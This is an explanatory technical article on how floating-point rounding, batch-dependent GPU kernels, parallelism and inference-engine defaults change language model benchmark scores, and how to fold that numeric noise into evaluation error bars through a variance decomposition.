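# Hardware and kernel numeric noise as a variance component in language model evaluation error bars

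## Why one model gets different scores on the same test

To evaluate a language model, evaluators give it a set of questions, mark the answers and report the average mark as its score. Careful evaluators add an error bar, a range that shows how far chance alone could have moved the score. Two well-known sources of chance are the selection of test questions and the partly random way most models choose their words. The computer's arithmetic is a less familiar source. A model with the same weights can answer the same question differently when an engineer moves it to another type of GPU (the graphics processors that run most language models), spreads it over four GPUs instead of two, or changes how many requests the machine handles together.

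Numeric noise is variation in a model's computed probabilities, and therefore possibly in its answers, caused only by the order and precision of floating-point operations. A configuration is a specific combination of GPU type and count, batch size (the number of requests processed together), number format, and inference engine (the software that feeds requests to the model), including the engine's version. A run is one pass of a model over all the questions of a test under one configuration.

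A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws the token at random according to the probabilities. Engineers call this random draw sampling, and it can change the model's answer to a given question. Statisticians also use "sampling" to mean choosing a test's questions from all those its author could have asked.

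Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so on paper two greedy runs should agree to the letter. In practice they often don't.

### Adding the same numbers in another order

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, as a limited string of binary digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the scale. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits, FP16 has 10, and BF16, the usual format for running language models, has 7. BF16 therefore has no value between 1 and 1.0078125, and any number in that gap rounds to one end or the other.

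Because every addition rounds its result, the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose exact sum is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back down to 1.0, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

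| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0000 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

Yuan and colleagues work through the example only for BF16 and FP32; the FP16 row follows from the same rounding rule. In their other example, which sums 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order of addition affects the last bits even in FP32, though the discrepancy is tiny.

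The example somewhat exaggerates what happens in a single step on a real GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the hardware multiplies BF16 numbers but keeps the running total in FP32, rounding to BF16 only when it stores the result. Changing the order of addition therefore alters only the last bits of the FP32 total at first. Rounding usually removes this difference, but occasionally the two totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The stored results then differ by a full BF16 step, and the difference passes into the next layer. Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model that Cankaya emulated bit for bit, has 36 layers.

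### What changes the order

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. It divides the work among many groups of threads, which compute partial results and then combine them. One processor core adding four numbers might add them from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. Two cores would more naturally add one pair each and then combine the sums, (a + b) + (c + d). Both methods are correct, but their results can differ in the last bits.

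Batch size matters because it determines how much work there is to share among the cores. When many requests arrive together, each core can compute whole sums. When there are few, some cores would stand idle, so a well-tuned kernel splits each sum among several of them. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints the code of one kernel that does this for attention, the operation by which a model looks back over earlier text. If the requests are long enough (at least 32 pages of stored context on average), the kernel's formula cuts the same request's sum into 64 parts when it runs alone, 9 parts in a batch of 8, and 3 parts in a batch of 32. The paper concerns kernels written by language-model agents, and Bao and colleagues confirmed a dependence on the batch in 19 of the 83 released kernels for which the test made sense.

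A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets bit-identical results regardless of which other requests the GPU processes with it. *CoRun* (2026) describes the standard way to achieve this, which is to split the sum the same way for every supported batch size.

When a model runs on several GPUs, whether their number affects its outputs depends on how they divide the model. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices and computes part of a sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. The number of GPUs therefore changes how the additions are grouped, which can change the rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this effect by using the same tree of pairwise additions, within and between GPUs, however many there are. Under pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds whole layers and passes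 its output to the next, so no sum is split between GPUs. When Cankaya spread a Mistral model over one, two and four GPUs this way, the outputs stayed identical. An evaluator who records only the number of GPUs therefore leaves out the information needed to tell whether that number could have affected the score.

GPU type can change the order of addition in ways that software cannot control. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication, add products in small blocks whose size is fixed in the hardware. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, a block holds eight BF16 products plus the running total, and other generations use different layouts. However, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), the tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S, the two GPU types that Yuan and colleagues compared, behave identically in the 16-bit formats. Differences between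 those two GPUs must therefore come from something else, such as the choice of kernel or the approximations that GPUs use for exponentials and square roots.

Software versions also contribute. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel library changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. The same experiments suggest a rough ranking by size of numerical discrepancy: number format has the largest effect, then the attention implementation, then GPU type, with batch size and tensor-parallel setup further down. The ranking by effect on scores could differ.

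### Server load rather than racing threads

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that atomic adds are almost never the cause of unrepeatable answers, though they are a common explanation. In an atomic add, GPU threads add their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order, so a kernel that uses atomic adds on floating-point numbers can give a different result every time. The computation that produces a token usually contains no atomic adds. In the paper's test, multiplying the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave the same bits each time.

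A server batches whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size varies with the load from other users. If the server's kernels are not batch-invariant, the batch size changes the order in which they add numbers. The server would return exactly the same answers given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot see the other requests, so the variation looks random to that user.

Horace He sampled 1,000 completions from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common occurred 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 completions were identical.

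The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it may not be typical. The causal claim is better supported, because changing the kernels eliminated the variation and other work has reached the same view by different methods. *LLM-42* (2026) also describes the kernels as deterministic for a given input and free of atomic reductions. Cankaya, using unmodified inference engines without special determinism settings, got bit-identical results whenever GPU type, software, number format, tensor-parallel setup and batch size stayed the same, even if the contents of the neighbouring requests changed. The exception was some models with weights compressed to integers, which gave different probabilities on repeated runs because of a kernel that does use atomic adds. In Qwen 3 8B, switching kernels made the problem appear or disappear with the same compressed weights. An evaluator using an integer-compressed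 model therefore can't assume that repeated runs will match, even at a constant batch size.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different hardware. Batch-invariant kernels can provide determinism, but results may still differ at the bit level on another type of GPU.

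Rounding differences affect a score only if they change a token, which requires a near-tie between the most probable tokens. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one such place in two BF16 answers to the same question. In one answer, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its margin, so the two answers differ from here on. The first token at which two outputs to the same prompt differ is called the divergence point. After it, the model is continuing two different texts, and further differences between them have little to do with rounding. Two differently worded answers may both be right, but sometimes they are not both right, and scores can then change. On a 30-question mathematics test, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model varied across configurations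 with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### What an error bar measures

The standard error of a score is the estimated standard deviation that the average would show if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual way to compute it, which treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For answers marked simply right or wrong, with an average score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions,

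$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

"Repeated" here means new questions and new answers, and Miller separates the two. Write the score on question $i$ as $x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's expected score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular answer, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. Then

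$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the question variance, which arises because questions differ in difficulty and the test contains only a sample of them. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the answer-sampling variance, which arises on a fixed question because the model draws its tokens at random. Each is a variance component, a part of the total variance attributed to one source. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise.

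Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer-sampling variance 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points. Averaging very many answers to each question would remove nearly all of the answer-sampling part and leave a standard error of about 1.3 points, which only more questions can reduce.

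Miller warns against using greedy decoding to remove the answer-sampling variance, because it can increase the question variance. For true-or-false questions with the same even spread of success probabilities, temperature zero makes the model always right where it had a better than even chance and always wrong elsewhere. The answer-sampling variance drops to zero, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging over repeated answers no longer helps. Wang makes a related point with two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, with no randomness in their answers. Another draw of 100 questions would typically move either count by about 5, so the lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

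Miller's formula has terms for the questions and the answers but none for the configuration. An evaluator who runs 500 questions once, on two A100s with a batch size of 32, computes the standard error from the spread of 500 marks that all come from that one setup. A colleague who runs the same model on four L40S cards may report a different score, even with the same questions, prompt and temperature. Does the usual error bar already cover this numeric noise?

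## Deciding which differences count as noise

An error bar covers only the differences that the evaluator treats as random. Suppose a model scores 80% on two A100s and 78% on four L40S cards. The 2-point gap may be noise, or it may be a property of the L40S setup that readers should know about. Which it is depends partly on its cause and partly on what the evaluator is using the score to claim.

### What the score is a claim about

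The narrowest claim an evaluator can make is that a model scores 80% on one configuration, such as two A100s running a specific version of an inference engine. Results on other hardware don't affect that claim, so the error bar needs to cover only variation from the questions and the sampled answers. Most people probably read a leaderboard score more broadly, as a claim about the model on any reasonable configuration. The A100 score is then one of many the evaluator could have obtained, and the error bar should include the spread among them.

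An evaluator may instead want to describe the model as a particular service delivers it to users. Batch size then varies with the load, and the server may reuse stored computations from earlier requests that began with the same text, a technique called prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that a score from such a server depends partly on what the server processed beforehand. For this purpose, each configuration should count in proportion to how often users encounter it, so a setup that handles 90% of the traffic should make up 90% of the average.

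Evaluators face the same choice with questions. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces a guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on the same data.

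Statisticians call a variable such as GPU type a factor, and its possible values levels. An evaluator who treats GPU type as a fixed factor reports a separate score for each level, such as 80% on the A100s and 78% on the L40S cards. An evaluator who treats it as a random factor regards the two setups as a sample from a larger set, reports the average of 79%, and includes the variance between setups in the error bar. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five incompatible definitions of "fixed" and "random" in the statistical literature. Under the most useful one here, a factor is fixed if the researcher is interested in its particular levels, and random if the researcher is interested in the population they come from. In Gelman's example, researchers study five medical treatments that they believe are the only ones, then learn that the five belong to a larger family. Their estimates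 for the five treatments stay the same, but the variance among them now also describes untried treatments.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give a rule for deciding whether a factor is fixed or random before seeing any data. If the published result is for a specific level, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy when the prompt contains two solved examples), the factor is fixed. If the result does not specify a level, and any level could stand in for any other, the factor is random. When in doubt, they treat it as fixed, because reporting levels separately when they agree only loses some statistical power, while averaging over levels that disagree can hide the main finding. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results shows only a 6.4-point lead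 for Qwen2-1.5B.

Li and Ni's cases concern prompts, but the rule also applies to configurations. The difficult part is its condition that any level could stand in for any other. McCullagh (2005), in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a reply to Gelman, accepts that assumption when levels are numerous or "faceless" (the statistician John Tukey's word) and calls it debatable in other cases, such as experiments whose main purpose is to compare specific levels. The mix of requests sharing a GPU with a test question is faceless in this sense, whereas people choose inference engines by name. A sensible starting point is therefore to treat server load as random and the engine and number format as fixed. Whether to treat GPU type as random or fixed depends on the claim being made.

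Treating a factor as random also requires enough levels to learn something about the population. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats scaffolds, the software that wraps a model to run it as an agent, as random because it asks whether a model's position would hold under a different scaffold. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient (roughly, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between models) was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval comes from resampling only the models, so it leaves out the uncertainty from testing only four scaffolds.

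### Setup errors in five inference engines

Two configurations can also differ because one is running a different test than the evaluator intended. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of this. It compares five engines that users run on their own machines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. The study ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B, on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems).

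Pape and colleagues held everything else as constant as they could. They used FP16 weights, greedy decoding, a batch size of one and a single H100 GPU, and they formatted the prompts themselves so that no engine would apply its own template. They ran every combination with 12 random seeds.

The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill, which scored 78.47% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 10 points lower with Ollama than with transformers. For each of the three Qwen3 models, the best and worst implementations differed by at most 0.4 points on GSM8K.

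Rounding caused little of the two large gaps. Ollama added a start-of-text token to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted, even with its raw-prompt option switched on. LMDeploy did the same for DeepSeek R1 Distill. Ollama also applied a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This suits mathematics poorly because solutions have to repeat their own numbers. Correcting each default separately changed the scores by the following percentage points.

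| Correction | Model and engine | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inserted start token | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Remove the inserted start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill, Ollama | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Remove the inserted start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill, LMDeploy | +4.70 | 0.00 |
| Set the repetition penalty to 1.0 | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Set the repetition penalty to 1.0 | DeepSeek R1 Distill, Ollama | +11.67 | +1.52 |

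The start token could not affect Qwen3 4B, whose template does not use one, and removing the penalty left its scores unchanged. The gains from making each correction alone may not add up when both are made. For DeepSeek R1 Distill on Ollama, the two GSM8K gains sum to 19.0 points, more than the whole gap between Ollama and the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B they sum to 10.0 points, almost the same as the 9.9-point gap. Pape and colleagues report no run with both corrections, so it is unknown how much of Ollama's gap could come from rounding.

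These defaults are biases, and an evaluator should correct them before estimating any variance. DeepSeek R1 Distill's GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 points across all six implementations. Removing the start token raises LMDeploy's score to 78.24%. If we then exclude Ollama, which has no fully corrected score, the other five scores fall between 78.24% and 78.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Treating the original 6.6 points as numeric noise would overstate the noise more than sixtyfold. The usual practice in measurement is to correct known systematic errors and include only the remaining uncertainty in the error bar.

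Whether a default setting counts as an error still depends on the claim being made. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) argue that, in tests of tool use, a fixed serving interface suits a comparison of models, while an evaluation of a deployable model and server together may reasonably include the server's own parsers and options. Similarly, someone who wants to know how well DeepSeek R1 Distill scores on GSM8K with Ollama's default settings should leave the penalty on and report 61.87%, but should not present that number as a result for the model alone.

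*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much defaults matter. The variance between engines was 0.00074 with deterministic decoding, 0.00112 with sampling under matched settings, and 0.00190 when each engine used its own defaults. The defaults therefore contributed about 41% of the last figure, while the variance under deterministic decoding, which may include hidden prompt changes, made up 39%. Most of the defaults' contribution seems to come from output length, since the variance was only 0.00118 when output was limited to 256 tokens.

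A length limit can lower accuracy far more than that. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same prompts and greedy decoding, changing only the maximum number of new tokens. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the answers. Three rules for extracting the final answer from the text gave scores ranging from 54.59% to 90.37% on one saved set of outputs.

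### Whether the remaining differences are random

Pape and colleagues also switched off individual optimizations that should affect only the arithmetic. One was prefix caching, which makes an engine process a prompt in pieces and so changes the order of the sums. Another was CUDA graphs, which record GPU operations so that the engine can replay them quickly. A third possible source of differences was tie-breaking. FP16 is coarse enough that two tokens sometimes get equal logits. PyTorch, the library underneath transformers, then picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while the choice in LMDeploy's kernel depends on thread timing.

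The largest effects were 3.54 points on GPQA, or 7 of the 198 questions. Switching off prefix caching in Ollama raised DeepSeek R1 Distill's score by that much, and using PyTorch's tie-breaking rule in LMDeploy lowered the model's score by the same amount. However, both comparisons started from the engine's original score, which was measured with the inserted start token in the prompt and, for Ollama, the penalty on. In vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, where the study identified no such defaults, no numeric change moved a GPQA score by more than 1.52 points, or 3 questions. On GSM8K, the changes in these three engines were below half a point.

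No optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. Of the 21 numeric changes that Pape and colleagues report for GPQA, 8 raised the score, 9 lowered it and 4 left it the same. The average change in score is almost zero, and the root mean square is 1.3 points. This is the best argument for treating such differences as random. The kernels may be deterministic, but an evaluator cannot predict whether an untried configuration will raise or lower the score.

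A net change of 7 questions could also come from an optimization with no general tendency to help or harm. Suppose the optimization changes whether the model is right on 30 of the 198 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The net change then has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 questions, so a net change of 7 would be unremarkable. If only 7 questions changed and all went in the same direction, the probability under the same assumption would be 1 in 64, and the evaluator should suspect a common shift, meaning a change in the expected score averaged over all questions. Both cases change the total score by the same amount, which is a good reason to follow Pape and colleagues' advice to publish the score on every question.

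The argument for treating a factor as random is weaker when the factor is the whole engine. Qwen3 4B gives the cleanest comparison, because neither of Ollama's defaults changed its scores. Its GPQA scores across the six implementations range from 34.81% to 38.89%, with an average of 36.3% and a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The two highest scores come from llama.cpp and Ollama, which both accumulate sums in FP32 during matrix multiplication. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the six are not independent draws from a population of engines. An evaluator who publishes "36.3% on any engine" would be generalizing from perhaps four or five distinct cases. It is safer to name the engine and treat only the variation within it, such as batch composition and cache state, as random.

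### What repeated runs on one engine miss

Repeating a greedy run with new seeds reveals almost none of this, because greedy decoding involves no random sampling. On GSM8K, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, most combinations of model and engine gave exactly the same score all 12 times. Most of the exceptions were in vLLM, where Qwen3 Thinking 30B's GPQA score had a standard deviation of 2.56 points. SimpleQA scores varied slightly, but GPT-4o-mini graded those answers and may have caused the variation.

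Ollama's score of 61.87% was perfectly repeatable, and so was LMDeploy's tie-breaking. DeepSeek R1 Distill scored 35.86% on GPQA in all 12 LMDeploy runs, although LMDeploy's kernel supposedly settles ties by a race. A different tie-breaking rule still moved the score by 3.54 points. A standard deviation of zero over repeated runs therefore does not show how far another configuration would shift the result. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from differences between engines.

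Such a shift can change which model comes out ahead. Qwen3 4B beats DeepSeek R1 Distill on GPQA by 35.86% to 33.33% with transformers, but loses by 35.35% to 35.86% with LMDeploy. Both models ran on the same engine in each comparison, so using a single engine does not prevent the reversal. When LMDeploy uses PyTorch's tie-breaking rule, Qwen3 4B leads again, by 34.85% to 32.32%.

The reversal was small, from a lead of five questions to a deficit of one, on a test where the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.4 points. It was also the only change in order from the reference among the 20 combinations of engine and test. Engine choice can change rankings mainly when the models are so close that the ranking was already doubtful.

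### How rarely papers name the engine

Readers can apply these distinctions only if they know which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 820 (36%) named the engine. Another 6,098 linked directly to a GitHub repository, and 3,860 of those (63%) specified the software their code needed, though not always the exact versions. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers, and agreed with it 88% to 96% of the time when they checked 50 papers by hand at each of three stages.

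The 36% applies only to papers without code, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. Still, a score reported without a named engine implies that it holds for any reasonable setup, but the evidence usually comes from only one. Readers cannot correct for this by adding a variance term for the engine, because they cannot tell whether the run had a setup error.

### Checking the setup before measuring noise

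When a score looks suspicious, Verma recommends checking the decoding settings first, then the output limit, answer extraction, test software and finally the engine's internals. The following procedure adapts that order to comparing two configurations. Apart from the truncation count, it needs only a few dozen questions.

1. Compare the prompt tokens. Log the token numbers that each engine actually feeds to the model, and check that they match the reference tokenizer's output exactly. Look first for an added, doubled or missing start token. Comparing the prompt text is not enough, because the engine can add the token after it receives the text.
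2. Set every decoding parameter explicitly, including those that seem irrelevant: temperature, top-p and top-k (which restrict the choice to the likeliest tokens), repetition penalty, stop conditions and maximum output length. A repetition penalty of 1.0 means no penalty. Then read the settings back from the engine's log where possible.
3. Count the answers that hit the length limit. If the share is more than a percent or so, raise the limit and run again. Reasoning models need particular care, because they can use up the whole limit before they begin the answer.
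4. Mark all outputs with the same version of the extraction program, and read some of the answers that it marks wrong.
5. Compare the log-probabilities of the top token with those from a reference implementation, using only the text before the divergence point. For most engines, Pape and colleagues found a root-mean-square difference below 0.01. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 10% in the probability itself. Reasoning models drift more, so 0.01 is not a strict threshold, but a large difference at the very first token suggests that the prompts or settings still differ.
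6. If any check fails, fix the cause and rerun both configurations. Do not average the faulty scores with the new ones. Once the checks pass, save the engine version, number format, cache setting and all decoding parameters with the score for each question.

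## Where numeric noise enters the standard error

Once an evaluator has corrected the setup errors and decided to treat the remaining differences between configurations as random, the error bar should include those differences. The usual standard error, which is computed from the spread of scores in a single run, already reflects effects that help on some questions and hurt on others. It misses any effect that raises or lowers scores on all questions together, because such a shift can't be detected from a single run.

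### Splitting a score into parts

Take the $k$-th answer that a model gives to question $i$ on configuration $c$, and score it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We can write that score as

$$s_{ick} = \mu + q_i + g_c + h_{ic} + e_{ick}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, the expected score over all questions and configurations that the evaluator's claim covers. The question effect $q_i$ is how much easier or harder question $i$ is than average. The common shift $g_c$ is how much configuration $c$ changes the expected score averaged over all questions, and the question-specific shift $h_{ic}$ is any further change on question $i$. The residual $e_{ick}$ is the chance variation in the particular answer.

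Suppose the overall mean is 0.70, and the model gets question 17 right 90% of the time, averaged over configurations. The question effect is then +0.20. If four L40S cards lower the average score by 1 percentage point, the common shift is −0.01, and we would expect 89% on question 17. If the model actually gets it right 86% of the time on those cards, the question-specific shift is −0.03. The residual is then +0.14 for a right answer and −0.86 for a wrong one.

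The split requires no theory of how GPUs behave, because each part is defined as what remains after subtracting the earlier ones. The parts therefore always add up to the score, and they are uncorrelated if the evaluator draws questions and configurations at random and independently of each other.

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a configuration that raises the average by a point cannot raise the score on a question that the model always gets right. Some of the question-specific shift therefore reflects this ceiling. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use generalized linear mixed models, which can add the effects on a scale without such limits. The choice of scale may not matter much overall. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*,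 found that differences between questions within a subject on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, made up 72.2% of the variance in scores on the ordinary scale and 71.4% on the log-odds scale.

### The variance of the average

Now let the evaluator run the same $N$ questions on each of $C$ configurations and collect $K$ answers for every pairing of a question with a configuration (a cell). The average score is

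$$\bar{s} = \mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c g_c + \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,c} h_{ic} + \frac{1}{NCK}\sum_{i,c,k} e_{ick}.$$

Averaging $M$ uncorrelated quantities that have the same variance divides that variance by $M$. Because the four sums are also uncorrelated with one another, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_h^2}{NC} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NCK}.$$

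The standard error is the square root of this total. The four variances on the right are the components for questions, common shifts, question-specific shifts and answer sampling. Each denominator is the number of separate values of that effect the evaluator has averaged. A run of 200 questions on one configuration contains 200 question effects and 200 question-specific shifts, but only one common shift.

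| What the evaluator adds | Question term | Common-shift term | Question-specific term | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | shrinks | unchanged | shrinks | shrinks |
| More configurations | unchanged | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |
| More answers per cell | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | shrinks |

$N$ should count questions that the test's author chose independently. Reading-comprehension tests often include several questions about one passage, and those questions tend to be easy or hard together. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

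Adding questions has the same limit when language models judge the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) considers judges that favour particular systems across the whole test. Only adding judges can average out that favouritism, yet the paper describes adding questions as the field's reflexive response to noise.

More runs do not reduce the common shift either, unless they use different configurations. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of a score into variation within a configuration and shifts between configurations, then divides the sum by the number of runs. That division is right if each run uses a newly drawn configuration. Ten runs on one server share the same shift, so averaging them does not reduce it.

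Their experiment spread the runs over H800, A800 and RTX 5090 GPUs. For Qwen-3-14B on the programming test LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation over ten results fell from 3.29 to 0.48 points. Each of the new results was an average of ten, which alone would cut the standard deviation roughly threefold. The mean also fell, from 54.7% to 43.5%. The configurations varied temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty along with the GPU, so neither change measures numeric noise. Averaging over such settings may give a more stable estimate of a different quantity.

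### Adding the wording of the prompt

Prompt wording fits into the same model. If the evaluator also tries $V$ versions of the prompt, each version has its own common effect on the score, an additional effect on particular questions, and possibly an additional effect on particular configurations. Messing gives a formula of this kind for items, prompts, models and temperatures, though without a term for hardware. Combining its prompt terms with the configuration terms above gives

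$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_h^2}{NC} + \frac{\sigma_{qw}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{gw}^2}{CV} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NCVK}.$$

The subscript $w$ stands for wording, and double subscripts mark effects specific to a pairing, such as one question with one prompt. Each component is divided by the number of different levels, or pairings of levels, that the evaluator has averaged over. The last term also includes any effect specific to one combination of question, configuration and prompt, although the strictly correct divisor for that effect is $NCV$.

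Messing requires all the prompts to have the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Similarly, two configurations must pass the setup checks before an evaluator treats their difference as noise. Four such prompts gave MMLU accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average.

Even a modest effect of this sort becomes a problem if the evaluator uses only one prompt and leaves the prompt term out of the error bar. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals that ignored prompt and judge effects contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed while the omitted error stayed the same size. Omitting a common shift has the same result.

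### What the usual standard error already contains

The law of total variance shows which parts are missing. For a score $S$ and any circumstance $Z$ that varies, such as the choice of question, the law states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid Z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Z)\big].$$

The first term is the variance of the expected score across circumstances. The second is the average variance of the score within a circumstance.

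Miller and Wang both condition on the question, which splits the total variance into question variance and answer-sampling variance. Miller uses this split to decide how many answers to collect per question. In the example where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting two answers per question reduces the variance of the average by a third compared with one, four by half, and six by five ninths.

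*Brittlebench* (2026) applies the law of total variance twice to separate question difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs. Its main analysis has only two components, so the prompt component can include variation between runs, and the paper treats it as an upper bound. Similarly, an evaluator with one answer per cell cannot distinguish question-specific numeric shifts from random variation in answer sampling.

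Treating numeric noise as a separate variance component often doesn't change the standard error of a single run. A score that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so if its mean is $p$, its variance is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. This holds whatever makes the score vary. The law of total variance divides this total among its sources, and counting numeric noise as one of them splits the total into smaller parts without increasing it.

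The usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, therefore covers everything that makes the marks in a run differ from one another, including the question effects, the question-specific shifts and the residuals. Measuring the question-specific numeric noise separately and adding it to this formula counts it twice.

The common shift is missing because it is the same for all $N$ marks. It moves their average but not their spread around the average. (For right-or-wrong scores, the spread changes very slightly as the average moves, but not enough to reveal the shift.)

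In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions with greedy decoding. It gets 130 right and 50 wrong on every configuration. Rounding decides the other 20, and the model gets each of them right on half of all configurations. Its expected score is therefore 70%.

Suppose first that the 20 unstable questions flip independently of one another. The question variance of 0.185 and the question-specific component of 0.025 add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, so the usual standard error of 3.24 points already includes the numeric noise. An evaluator who repeats the test on many configurations will see the score vary with a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Combining this figure with the standard error gives 3.43 points, which is too large because it counts the noise twice.

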